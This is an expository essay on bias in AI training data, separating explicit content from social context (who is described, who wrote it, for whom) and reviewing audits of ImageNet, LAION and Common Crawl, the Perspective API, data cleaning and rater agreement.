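# Explicit Content and Social Context in Research on Machine-Learning Bias

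## What counts as bias in training data, and two places to look for it

Machine-learning models that generate text or pictures get most of their abilities from training data. Developers collect this data from billions of examples that people made for other purposes, such as forum posts, news stories, product pages and holiday photographs. If the data portrays a group of people badly or barely includes them, the model tends to reproduce that fault, which researchers usually call bias.

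Researchers have looked for bias in training data in two places. The first is an item's explicit content, such as slurs, openly derogatory language, or pornographic imagery. A program can search documents for slurs and images for nudity, and developers can discard whatever it flags. The second is the item's social context, meaning whom it describes, who made it, and who its intended audience was. A sentence with no offensive words can still seriously harm a group, and whether it does often depends on facts that a search of the sentence won't find.

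### From web page to training data

Text collection usually begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes an archive of such copies, and many developers start from it. They strip out menus, adverts and page code, discard duplicates, and run pretraining filters, which are rules or models that remove documents before training starts. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a word on the list. The result is a very long run of plain text, which may or may not include the author's name, the name of the site and the readers' comments.

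For images, the collector looks for pictures with a short description in the page's code, usually text that site owners provide for blind visitors' screen readers. A second model often scores how well the description fits the picture, and the collector keeps the pairs that score above some threshold. LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion pairs released in 2022, was built this way. A captioned image can therefore be the work of two people who never met, the photographer and the caption writer.

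A language model is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to each possibility, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. If nine in ten sentences about a nurse go on to say "she", a well-trained model will give "she" a probability near nine in ten. Image generators learn similar associations between words and arrangements of pixels. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) mention that the preferences and feedback of human raters also influence models, and argue that models make words but people make the meaning. Similarly, the training text preserves what somebody wrote but loses most of the context in which they wrote it.

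### Bias, and the harm it does

In statistics, "bias" means the gap between an estimate's average and the true value. In work on fairness, it has several meanings. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes research on image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to pictures, for putting quite different moral concerns under "unfairness", "bias" or "discrimination". The paper does not define bias. A usable definition of bias in training data is a systematic pattern in how the data portray or leave out a social group, of a kind that makes a model trained on them liable to lower that group's standing. This excludes a single nasty post, which is not systematic, and skews that hurt nobody, such as having more pictures of cats facing left than right.

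A drawback of this definition is that two people who disagree about what lowers a group's standing will disagree about whether a collection is biased. But removing that clause would only hide the disagreement. Katzman and colleagues found that, in existing measurements, researchers mostly treat certain properties of a dataset as self-evidently bad and rarely connect them to any concrete harm.

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is portrayed or omitted. Its counterpart, allocational harm, is the unfair denial of an opportunity or a resource, usually in hiring, lending or housing. A tagging system doesn't allocate these things, but it does affect what people believe about each other. Katzman and colleagues cite earlier findings that a search engine returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls", and that some taggers systematically label female doctors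 as nurses. They also describe systems that tend to give men tags about their profession and women tags about their looks. Each of those tags may be correct, but the overall pattern is still harmful. Because the harm is to a group's standing, it affects all the members, including those who never use the software.

### Internal features and external relations

An internal feature is a property that can be identified from a text or image alone, such as a word on a given list or visible nudity. More strictly, a property is internal if any two texts with the same words, or any two images with the same pixels, must either both have it or both lack it.

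An external relation is a fact linking the item to people outside it. The three most important are which person or group the item describes (the subject), who wrote, photographed, captioned or labelled it (the describer), and whom the describer made it for or addressed it to (the audience).

We can test whether a judgement of an item depends on anything external by keeping the words or pixels fixed, changing the subject, describer or audience, and seeing whether the judgement changes. A judgement rests on internal features alone if it stays the same for every combination of subject, describer and audience. A single change that alters the judgement is therefore enough to prove that it depends on something external. If several changes leave it the same, it may still depend on something external, because another change might alter it.

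Three things must be fixed before the test means anything: the judgement, the language and the item. The judgement matters because "demeans the people it describes" may change, while "contains a word on the list" never will. The language matters because "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. What counts as the item is the least obvious of the three, as a case discussed by Katzman and colleagues shows. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Neither the tag nor the picture would have been a problem by itself. If the item is the tag, the offence lies in its relation to something outside it, because the same tag would be accurate on a photograph of gorillas. If the item is the tag and picture together, the offence is inside the item, and a program that read both could in principle find it. But the program would have to be told what to look for, and Katzman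 and colleagues think nobody is likely to be able to list all such pairings in advance.

### One sentence in three settings

Take the sentence "The islanders do things in their own time." It contains no offensive word.

An islander jokes about islanders' lateness to friends at a dinner that is running two hours late. The speaker is included in the joke and everyone at the table knows plenty of punctual islanders, so it is hard to see whom it harms. Now a mainland employer writes the same sentence in a job reference for an islander. References express criticism politely, so the recipient will read the remark as a warning about this applicant, who may lose the job over it. The applicant then loses a resource because of a portrayal, so the two kinds of harm can occur together. In a third case, a travel writer puts the sentence in a magazine for foreign readers. Nobody loses a job, but most of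 those readers have never met an islander, and if they read the same remark every summer, they will come to think of islanders as charming and not quite serious. This is a mild representational harm, and a model trained on forty years of such magazines would learn the portrayal from many repetitions.

The settings differ in several respects at once, so a stricter comparison changes one thing at a time. If a visitor from the mainland makes the joke at the same dinner with the same friends, it seems a little less friendly. If the islander makes it with a mainland recruiter at the table, it becomes risky. If the travel writer uses the sentence in the same magazine but "the islanders" are the British, it becomes a remark about stubborn independence and hardly suggests laziness. The eight words are the same in every case, but their effect depends on who says them, who hears them and whom they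 describe.

Any program that receives only those eight words must return the same score every time. This includes a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive raters would find a text, however good it is. Real documents are longer, and a program can use the rest of the text to guess who was writing for whom. A travel article, for example, also contains hotel prices and advice to visitors. Internal features like these can be evidence of external relations, sometimes good evidence, but the relations themselves are still outside the text. The evidence can also be lost when cleaning software drops the byline or another site copies the sentence without its surroundings.

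The meaning of an image also depends on where it appears. The same snapshot of a barefoot child in a yard is a family picture in her mother's album and a symbol of poverty in a charity's appeal to donors abroad.

### Where the three questions come from

Two of the questions, who describes and for whom, are old ones in the study of communication. Their best-known form comes from the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, who wrote in *The structure and function of communication in society* (1948) that an act of communication can conveniently be described by answering "Who / Says What / In Which Channel / To Whom / With What Effect?" He assigned a branch of research to each question. Control analysis studies the communicator, content analysis the message, media analysis the channel, audience analysis the people reached, and effect analysis the impact on them. A search for explicit content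 is content analysis in this sense, while the describer and the audience fall under control analysis and audience analysis.

Lasswell gave his own example of how the same words can mean different things to different audiences. A foreign correspondent becomes so absorbed in the country he covers that he writes of "left" and "center" without remembering that readers at home have no direct equivalents in their experience. Lasswell also distinguished people who merely handle messages, such as printers and telegraph linemen, from those who control their content, such as editors and censors. Developers who assemble training data are closer to editors once they decide which documents to drop, although they can look like handlers because they write none of the data.

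His list has no "about whom". The people a message describes fall under "what", and they have no position of their own in the scheme unless they also send or receive the message. The Panamanian American philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff is the better source for that third question. *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (Alcoff, 1991) starts from true stories, including one about Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native Canadian women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside because her books were disempowering Native authors, and she agreed. No one doubted Cameron's intentions. The complaint was about the effect of such books when she wrote them. Her case is a real example of the hold-fixed test, because the same pages by a Native author would not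 have drawn that objection.

Alcoff finds two claims behind worries of this sort. The first is that a speaker's social location affects the meaning and truth of what they say, so no one can simply assume they can rise above it. The second is that some privileged locations are dangerous to speak from, because privileged people who spoke on behalf of the less privileged have in many cases strengthened the oppression they meant to relieve. She deliberately treats speaking *for* others and speaking *about* them together, since someone who describes a group's situation may well be speaking in its place, and someone who speaks for a group can hardly avoid conveying information about it. This extends her argument to training data, where very little of the text claims to speak for anyone but a great deal of it is about someone. She also quotes the filmmaker and theorist Trinh T. Minh-ha, who describes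 anthropology as mainly a conversation of "us" with "us" about "them", in which the people being described take no part.

None of this means that people may describe only their own group. Alcoff asks whether speaking for others is ever valid, but she does not assume that it never is. She points out that groups have no obvious boundaries, so it is unclear, for example, whether a white woman can speak for all women. A privileged person who stays silent may also be shirking a duty to speak against oppression. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, in an account of her work from Stanford University, has since raised a related worry that arguments based on insiders' special knowledge might reinforce the idea that all members of a group share an essential identity. Whether a description was written by a member of the group (in-group authorship) or by anyone else (out-group authorship) should affect how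 one reads it, but does not settle whether it is accurate or fair.

A harder objection is that the definition of bias above relies on someone's view of what lowers a group's standing. Hinterberger (2007), in *Feminism and the Politics of Representation*, raises the same objection to Alcoff, who holds that a speaker's location matters only so far as it affects what the speech brings about, and that speech should empower oppressed people. Hinterberger replies that this assumes we already know who the oppressed are and what is good for them, and she asks who gets to decide which effects are desirable. The hold-fixed test can still be used, because it only shows whether a judgement depends on external relations. But anyone who reports a result should say whose judgement it was, because the islanders and the magazine's readers may disagree about the travel article.

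### Why "who gets described" is a relation

One might object that the subject should not be listed as an external relation, because texts usually name the people they describe. A program can count how often the word "islanders" appears, for example.

As noted earlier, the word in a single item is internal, but which islanders it refers to is not. The more important part of asking who gets described concerns the whole collection, or corpus, and whether some people appear in it more or less often than they should. Answering that requires both a count and a reference population to compare it with. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 photographs with the caption "doctor", and 300 of them show women. If half of all doctors are women, the corpus shows them at 0.6 times their actual share, but if three in ten are, it matches the profession exactly. This is the hold-fixed test applied to a corpus: the photographs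 stay the same, but the verdict changes with the population outside. In general, the measure is *p*/*q*, where *p* is a group's share of the corpus and *q* is its share of the reference population, which has to come from outside the corpus.

The right baseline for measuring bias depends on what the model is for. Katzman and colleagues report that studies of image collections typically compare them with a uniform distribution, meaning equal numbers from each group. The 300 photographs fall short of that standard regardless of the profession's actual makeup. If the baseline were the profession's current makeup, a corpus that reproduced an existing imbalance would count as unbiased.

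The clearest case is a group that never appears in the data. Its *p* is zero, but a filter can't detect the omission by checking documents, because the fault isn't in any of them. Someone has to know already that the group exists. Even *p* isn't a simple count, because photographs are seldom labeled with the gender or ethnicity of the people in them, so a person or a classifier has to assign these from appearance. Katzman and colleagues count that practice as a source of representational harm in its own right, since sorting faces into men and women relies on the assumptions that gender is visible and that there are only two genders.

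## What studies of explicit content have found, and how much of the field they make up

Researchers audit a training set by examining its contents after it has been assembled. Several of the best-known audits looked for slurs, hateful language and pornography, and all of them found some. Their counts vary enormously with the method, and some of what troubled the auditors most could not be seen by looking at an item alone.

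### Slurs as category names

Early image collections took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by synonym and files each group under a broader term. WordNet contains slurs, and Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails from MIT, inherited them as categories. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) was the first audit of the collection. It found ethnic slurs, including the n-word, among the category names and counted the pictures filed under them. Finding the slurs required no classifier because they were category names. MIT withdrew the collection after journalists reported on a draft of the paper. The headline of VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* gives racist and offensive content as the reason.

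Prabhu and Birhane examined the images in ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled pictures. They ran existing models over the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use to estimate how many people each picture showed, their ages and genders, and how likely the picture was to contain nudity. (They stress that guessing gender from a photograph is scientifically flawed.) They used the nudity scores to identify five categories, including bikinis, miniskirts and bras. They then searched by hand and found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or had been taken by voyeurs photographing people on beaches or up their skirts.

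Prabhu and Birhane explain that they object to the absence of consent rather than to the content of the images, which are only 62 out of more than a million. With a face-search engine, they easily matched people in such pictures, most of them women, to their real names. Consent cannot be determined from the pixels alone. A beach photograph of a hired model and one taken by a stranger from behind a dune could be identical, and both would get the same nudity score.

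### ImageNet's "unsafe" labels

The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people. When the team built it in 2009, they dropped any category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but many offensive labels remained. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes a more thorough attempt. Twelve graduate students read the labels with their definitions and sorted them into offensive, sensitive and safe. Offensive labels, such as slurs and profanities, were bad in themselves, while sensitive labels could cause offence if applied inappropriately. The instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "Woman" and "thief" as examples of sensitive labels. Students had to reject any label they were unsure about.

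According to The Art Newspaper (2019), ImageNet classed 438 of the 1,593 rejected labels as offensive regardless of context and the other 1,155 as sensitive. Nearly three quarters of the rejected labels were therefore excluded because of how somebody might use them. One of these, "orphan", describes some children accurately but is an insulting guess about others, and you can't tell which from the word alone. The distinction between the two classes was also unclear. The students were told to class labels with negative connotations as sensitive, but ImageNet's public definition of "offensive" includes negative characterisations such as "racist".

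After drawing this distinction, the team decided to remove both classes, along with about 600,000 images. There is a reasonable case for that, because the makers of a dataset can't control who will later apply "orphan" to whom. But removing both avoids the question of context, and it discards harmless descriptions, such as "Zen Buddhist", together with the insults.

Of the 1,239 labels that passed, the team advised against using another 1,081 because paid online raters found them hard to picture. Search engines return images even for words that have no typical appearance, and for "Bahamian" these are likely to show people in traditional costume. The images for the remaining 158 labels were still unbalanced. In a sample of 13,900 images, people with dark skin appeared in 6.2% of the average category's images, but in 66.4% of those for "rapper". A search for offensive labels would not have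 found this imbalance, because "rapper" is not an offensive label.

In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the cleaned version of the dataset, released in 2021. It kept the categories "stranger" and "friend", although a person can be a stranger only in relation to someone else. It also kept "sleeper", which contained candid pictures of people asleep on trains and in parks. Luccioni and Crawford point out that the ImageNet team never defined "safe", which makes it hard to tell for whom such images are supposed to be safe. More than 25,000 images from deleted categories also remained under other labels. For example, pictures once labeled "lover" now appeared under "bosom".

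Few developers adopted the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 downloadable models, 20 of which dated from after its release, and found that one had used it. Another 24 had used the 2011 original, and 38 had used copies that Google or Microsoft kept in-house. The rejected labels also remained in other collections. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 in Tencent-ML-Images, a large collection that also draws on WordNet.

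### Pornography and hateful captions in LAION

Captions from the open web are harder to clean than a list of labels because there are hundreds of millions of them. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B with about 414 million captioned images. They first typed ordinary words into its public search page. Searches for "Aunty", "Asian", "Latina" and even "big" returned pornography, and some results showed rape.

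The search software might have been partly to blame, so the researchers also analyzed the captions directly. For every caption containing a chosen word, they checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained any of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" and "hot". They found a match for 28.2% of the 37,769 captions with "Latina", 34.1% of the 34,516 with "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, and 16.4% of the 16,766 with "Nun". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole collection were unsafe.

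These percentages are rough. "Hot" has many innocent uses and also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", which are common in web addresses, so the check may have flagged many ordinary pictures. The audit also had no control word, such as "European", for comparison. Still, LAION's own classifier marked only 164 of the 11,782 flagged "Desi" images as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe, so at least one of the two methods was badly wrong. The audit set out to find explicit content, but its searches also showed that pornography turned up under everyday words for women from particular groups, a pattern that a total for the whole collection would hide.

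*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found a higher share of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, than in the smaller LAION-400M. The study was testing an argument some developers had made, that a dataset's size makes up for poor captions. It sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one, and ran them through a classifier that detects misogyny and racism. A caption counted as hateful if the classifier gave that a probability above one half. The hateful share was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one, which is about 15% higher. The paper's abstract gives a deliberately cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the error range for the smaller collection (0.304%) with the bottom of the range for the larger one (0.341%).

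The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it doesn't prove that size was the cause. LAION had also lowered the minimum score for how well a caption fits its image from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. The classifier also adds some uncertainty. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a caption complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. The caption contains no slur, and many readers would sooner call it partisan than hateful.

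Birhane and colleagues also checked whether removing explicit images would remove hateful captions. About 6.25% of captions were hateful for images that LAION's classifier had flagged, compared with 0.24% for other images. Given the overall rate of 0.344%, this implies that discarding every flagged image would remove only about three in ten hateful captions. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive images.

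The most serious finding about LAION-5B came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported more than 3,000 entries that he suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the collection offline and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported images of child sexual abuse in NudeNet, a collection of about 700,000 pictures that developers use to train nudity detectors. These cases are the best argument for searching a collection item by item, because such images have to be removed regardless of their intended audience.

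### Hate speech and pornography in web text

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) carried out an early audit of the text in Common Crawl. They sampled a random 1% of the files from its late-2020 archive, about 5.8 million pages. They looked for hate speech with a word list and two classifiers: HateSonar, which relies largely on word counts, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social-media posts. They looked for pornography with only a list of terms from adult websites. They also sorted the pages into three equal groups using a common quality test, which measures how predictable a page is to a language model trained on good text such as Wikipedia.

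| Pages flagged by | All pages | Best third | Worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more listed hate terms | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
| 3 or more listed hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| 10 or more listed hate terms | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| 3 or more listed sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |

The word list classes between about 1% and 18% of pages as hateful, depending on how many listed terms a page must contain. Luccioni and Viviano settled on three, because word lists produce many false positives. At that setting all the methods give totals between 4% and 6%, but this is weak evidence that any of the totals is right, because the methods flagged such different material. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, and many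 of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

The quality test worked well against pornography, which was about seven times as common in the lowest-quality third of pages as in the highest-quality third, but it did little about hate speech. By DELIMIT's count, hate speech was slightly more common in the highest-quality third than across all pages, so a developer who relied on this filter would have kept a good deal of hateful text because it was well written.

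Luccioni and Viviano add that Common Crawl over-represents young English speakers from developed countries. They had to take this from statistics on internet access, because none of their detectors measures who wrote the text.

### How much of the research is about explicit content

Many audits have searched for slurs and pornography, but neither of two literature reviews supports the claim that research on bias as a whole has mostly done so.

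*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language software, all from before May 2020. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. Only 17 dealt with hate-speech detection, and some of the work on detection examines detectors' unfairness to writers, such as their tendency to score tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues criticize researchers for using "racial bias" to mean both prejudice in a text and prejudice against its author.

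They also sorted the papers by the harm that their methods measure or reduce, counting some papers more than once. Stereotyping was the most common, with 58 papers. Other representational harms, including denigrating language and software that works less well for some people, accounted for 43. Only four papers dealt with allocational harm, although 30 gave it as a motive.

The later review, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), covers 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years. Of these, 151 (79.9%) studied gender bias, 57 studied racial or ethnic bias, and 36 studied religious bias. Thirty-seven papers (19.6%) focused on gender and occupation, for example on whether a model treats doctors as male by default. The usual reason researchers gave for choosing gender was convenience, because datasets with gender labels already exist.

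The 79.9% figure counts papers by the group they are about, so it would include a paper on sexist slurs and doesn't prove that the field studies stereotypes rather than explicit content. The 19.6% figure is better evidence, since a link between "doctor" and "he" involves no offensive word, but it covers only a fifth of the papers.

Both reviews also leave out much of the work on datasets. Blodgett and colleagues discarded papers that used language software to measure bias in text or in society, and Ghosh and Wilson kept papers that study AI systems. An audit like Luccioni and Viviano's could easily fall outside both, so neither review can show what share of all bias research such audits make up.

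Audits of large web collections have mostly counted hateful text and pornography. Filtering also targets explicit content. LAION tags its images for nudity, and Birhane and colleagues describe how an earlier captioned collection, Conceptual Captions, used detectors for pornography and profanity. Toxicity tests, by definition, check for abusive language. Some audits have examined other things. Yang and colleagues list earlier studies of the ages and genders of the people in ImageNet, and others which found that most of its images come from Europe and the United States. Research on stereotyped associations, which is a large part of the field, does not focus on explicit content.

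### What an association test measures

Studies of association look past offensive words, so they might seem to deal with social context already. They do so only in part.

An embedding gives each word a position in a space with many dimensions, and words that people use in similar surroundings end up close together. In the Word Embedding Association Test, which dates from 2017, researchers choose two sets of names, such as names common among African Americans and names common among European Americans. They also choose a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones. For each name *w* they calculate

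*s*(*w*) = (average similarity of *w* to the pleasant words) − (average similarity of *w* to the unpleasant words)

and then compare the average *s* for the two sets of names. As Blodgett and colleagues recount, the African-American names turned out to lie closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. The text need not contain a single slur for this to happen. A long run of crime reports could be enough.

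The test gives some information about the subject, because the names stand for groups of people, but none about the describer or the audience. A word's position depends on all its uses in the corpus taken together, and the software that calculates it receives only the text. If different people had written the same documents for different readers, *s* would be the same. "Islander" gets only one position even if the corpus contains both the islanders' jokes among friends and forty years of travel magazines.

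A language model usually doesn't know who wrote its training text, so it can learn little beyond the associations in it. But a developer can't decide from the associations alone whether one is a fault or what to do about it. A corpus might strongly link "women" with "violence" because it contains pornography or because it contains the annual reports of women's shelters. The score could be the same either way, but a sensible developer would delete the pornography and keep the reports. To find out which source produced the link, the developer could calculate the score separately for each one. That requires provenance, a record of where each document came from and who made it, which the cleaned text may no longer include.

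In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) make the broader complaint that many examinations of datasets have focused on their contents, and relatively few on the norms, values and assumptions behind them. The fault they mention in the contents is the underrepresentation of minorities, so their remark is not evidence of a preoccupation with slurs. It applies equally to researchers who count faces, since they too take the collection and its categories as given. Hanna and colleagues identify three assumptions in the main texts about ImageNet, namely that researchers should keep accumulating data, that meaning should be constructed by computation, and that some of the people who do the work can stay invisible.

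The dispute over ImageNet's labels illustrates the difference. Yang and colleagues asked which of 2,832 labels for people were acceptable. Luccioni and Crawford think it is wrong to assign people an identity from a photograph without their consent, even if the label is inoffensive.

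## Why explicit content was studied first

Researchers seldom record why they looked for slurs and pornography before anything else, so explaining their choice involves some guesswork. Five explanations are plausible. Detectors for explicit content already existed, training datasets had lost most of the information about who wrote what for whom, and raters may agree more easily about explicit content. Laws and company policies also single it out, and it includes some of the worst material on the internet. The evidence that these conditions existed is mostly good, but the evidence that they determined what researchers studied is much weaker.

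### Ready-made tools

The simplest tool for finding hate speech is a list of words. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems et al., 2021) compared English hate-speech datasets and found that most were skewed towards explicit abuse because their makers had gathered posts by searching for slurs, the names of racial groups, or phrases such as "I hate" followed by a group's name. Swear words appeared in 69.8% of the hateful posts in a 2017 dataset built from a list of hate terms, and in 73.9% of those in a 2018 dataset built from offensive terms. They appeared in 7.8% of the hateful posts in a dataset collected without keyword searches from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. A detector trained on either of the first two datasets would learn to associate hate with swearing.

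Developers of language models took similar shortcuts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts pretraining filters into web address blocklists, word blocklists and classifiers. The makers of C4, a cleaned web collection that Google used to train its T5 model, removed every page containing an entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". DeepMind filtered the data for its 2021 model Gopher with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography. Both filters were already available, so developers could use them without defining harm themselves.

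The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators could not read every comment. Jigsaw had crowd workers rate comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Since 2017, websites have been able to send Perspective a text and get back an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a reader is to find it toxic.

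At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other detectors, 61 to test language models, 50 to measure abuse in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Lucy Vasserman, Jigsaw's head of engineering, said in a 2023 interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. She described the usual test, RealToxicityPrompts, in which a model completes half-sentences chosen to provoke toxic output and Perspective scores the completions.

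Hartmann and colleagues attribute this success partly to the service being free, fast, available in 18 languages and backed by Google's name. They add that once the main benchmarks relied on it, researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it too. They acknowledge that their evidence for this self-reinforcing effect is qualitative. Their count also includes only papers that involve Perspective, so it shows wide use but not what those researchers would have studied without it.

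Relying on Perspective changed what researchers meant by "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether people leave depends on who is reading, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that toxic posts often attract replies and keep people reading. In practice, researchers chose a cut-off, such as 0.7, and called everything above it toxic. Some then used the labels to train new detectors or to filter text for language models, and used Perspective again to evaluate the results. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity was reduced to a single system's decision threshold.

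Relying on Perspective made some errors hard to notice. For example, Perspective shares other detectors' bias against African-American English, so filtering with it removes a disproportionate amount of that dialect from the training data. If Perspective also grades the finished model, the grade won't show the loss. What counted as toxic also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained its models without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

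The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and offers no help with moving to another. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still examine how it behaved. Its definition will outlast the service, since the most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

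This is the best documented of the five explanations. Many researchers did use the tools for the purposes that matter here. But it doesn't explain why people had built tools for explicit content. Perspective was built because publishers had comment sections to moderate.

### Lost context

Another explanation is that researchers measured what was left in the data. The travel article about the islanders, for example, might appear on the magazine's website with the writer's name, the date, a menu of holiday destinations and an advert for flights, all of which can be missing from the data.

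When a crawler visits a magazine's web page, it saves the page's code, its address and the date of the visit. It doesn't save who reads the site because the page doesn't contain that information, although the magazine may have it.

Next, cleaning software removes the menus and adverts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes such a procedure. On this page, the menus and adverts were the best evidence that the article was meant for tourists, though for most purposes they are clutter. The software may also remove the byline and date if they are outside the main text.

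Then the developers remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes reducing 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion through rule-based filtering and three rounds of deduplication. The first round computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. Suppose an islanders' newspaper had reprinted the travel article, without comment, for its own readers to laugh at. The two texts would have the same fingerprint, so only one would be kept, and the data would no longer show that the article had two very different audiences. Deduplication treats two documents with the same words as the same document, regardless of their external relations.

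The site's address often survives all this, but the model doesn't normally see it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that people judge a text partly by its source, while standard training treats all documents as equivalent. They put the site's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments) did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Experiments with scrambled addresses suggested that the names helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

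In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) similarly labelled news articles with their address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preferences shifted when the country changed. When told the country during the test, their largest model shifted correctly on 24.1% of the question pairs if it had been trained with the labels, and on 21.4% if it had not. The gain was small, but the labels used information the collection already contained.

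Researchers can also recover some information about who wrote a text. *AboutMe* (2024) paired pages from Common Crawl with the "about" pages of the same websites, where the creators describe themselves. This works only for sites with an "about" page, and a site's creator didn't necessarily write everything on the site.

The loss of context is therefore well documented, but it only partly explains the focus on explicit content. Developers often had the addresses and did not use them. Hate-speech researchers took many of their posts from Twitter, where every post has an account name and a date. Rieder and Skop note that a moderation system could consider the surrounding conversation or a commenter's history, but Perspective scores each text by itself. People who audited a finished collection had only what its makers had kept, but others had at least some of the context and designed their methods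 to ignore it.

### Agreement between raters

A labelled dataset is hard to defend if its raters disagree. If raters agree about slurs and pornography but not about implied insults, researchers have a practical reason to prefer explicit content.

Raw percentages are a poor measure of agreement, because raters will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Fleiss's kappa (κ) and Krippendorff's alpha (α), which have the general form

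agreement = (observed − expected by chance) / (1 − expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters would match on half the posts by chance and actually match on three quarters, the value is 0.5. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

Comparisons between questions are fairest when the same raters answer them about the same posts. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers in the United States and Canada answer several questions about each of 44,671 social media posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and check more than half of them for adult content.

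| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Is the post lewd or sexual? | α = 0.62 |
| | Is it offensive? | α = 0.51 |
| | Does it target a group? | α = 0.48 |
| | Did the author mean to offend? | α = 0.46 |
| | Does the author belong to the group? | α = 0.17 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, eight languages | Is it adult content? | κ = 0.71 |
| | Is it hateful, offensive or neutral? | κ = 0.47 |
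| Tonneau and colleagues, four English-speaking countries | Is it adult content? | κ = 0.53 |
| | Is it hateful, offensive or neutral? | κ = 0.57 |

Raters agreed more about sexual content in two of the three comparisons, but slightly less in the samples from English-speaking countries. The pattern is much weaker for verbal abuse. Agreement on whether a post was offensive (0.51) was barely higher than agreement on whether it targeted a group (0.48). None of these figures reaches 0.80.

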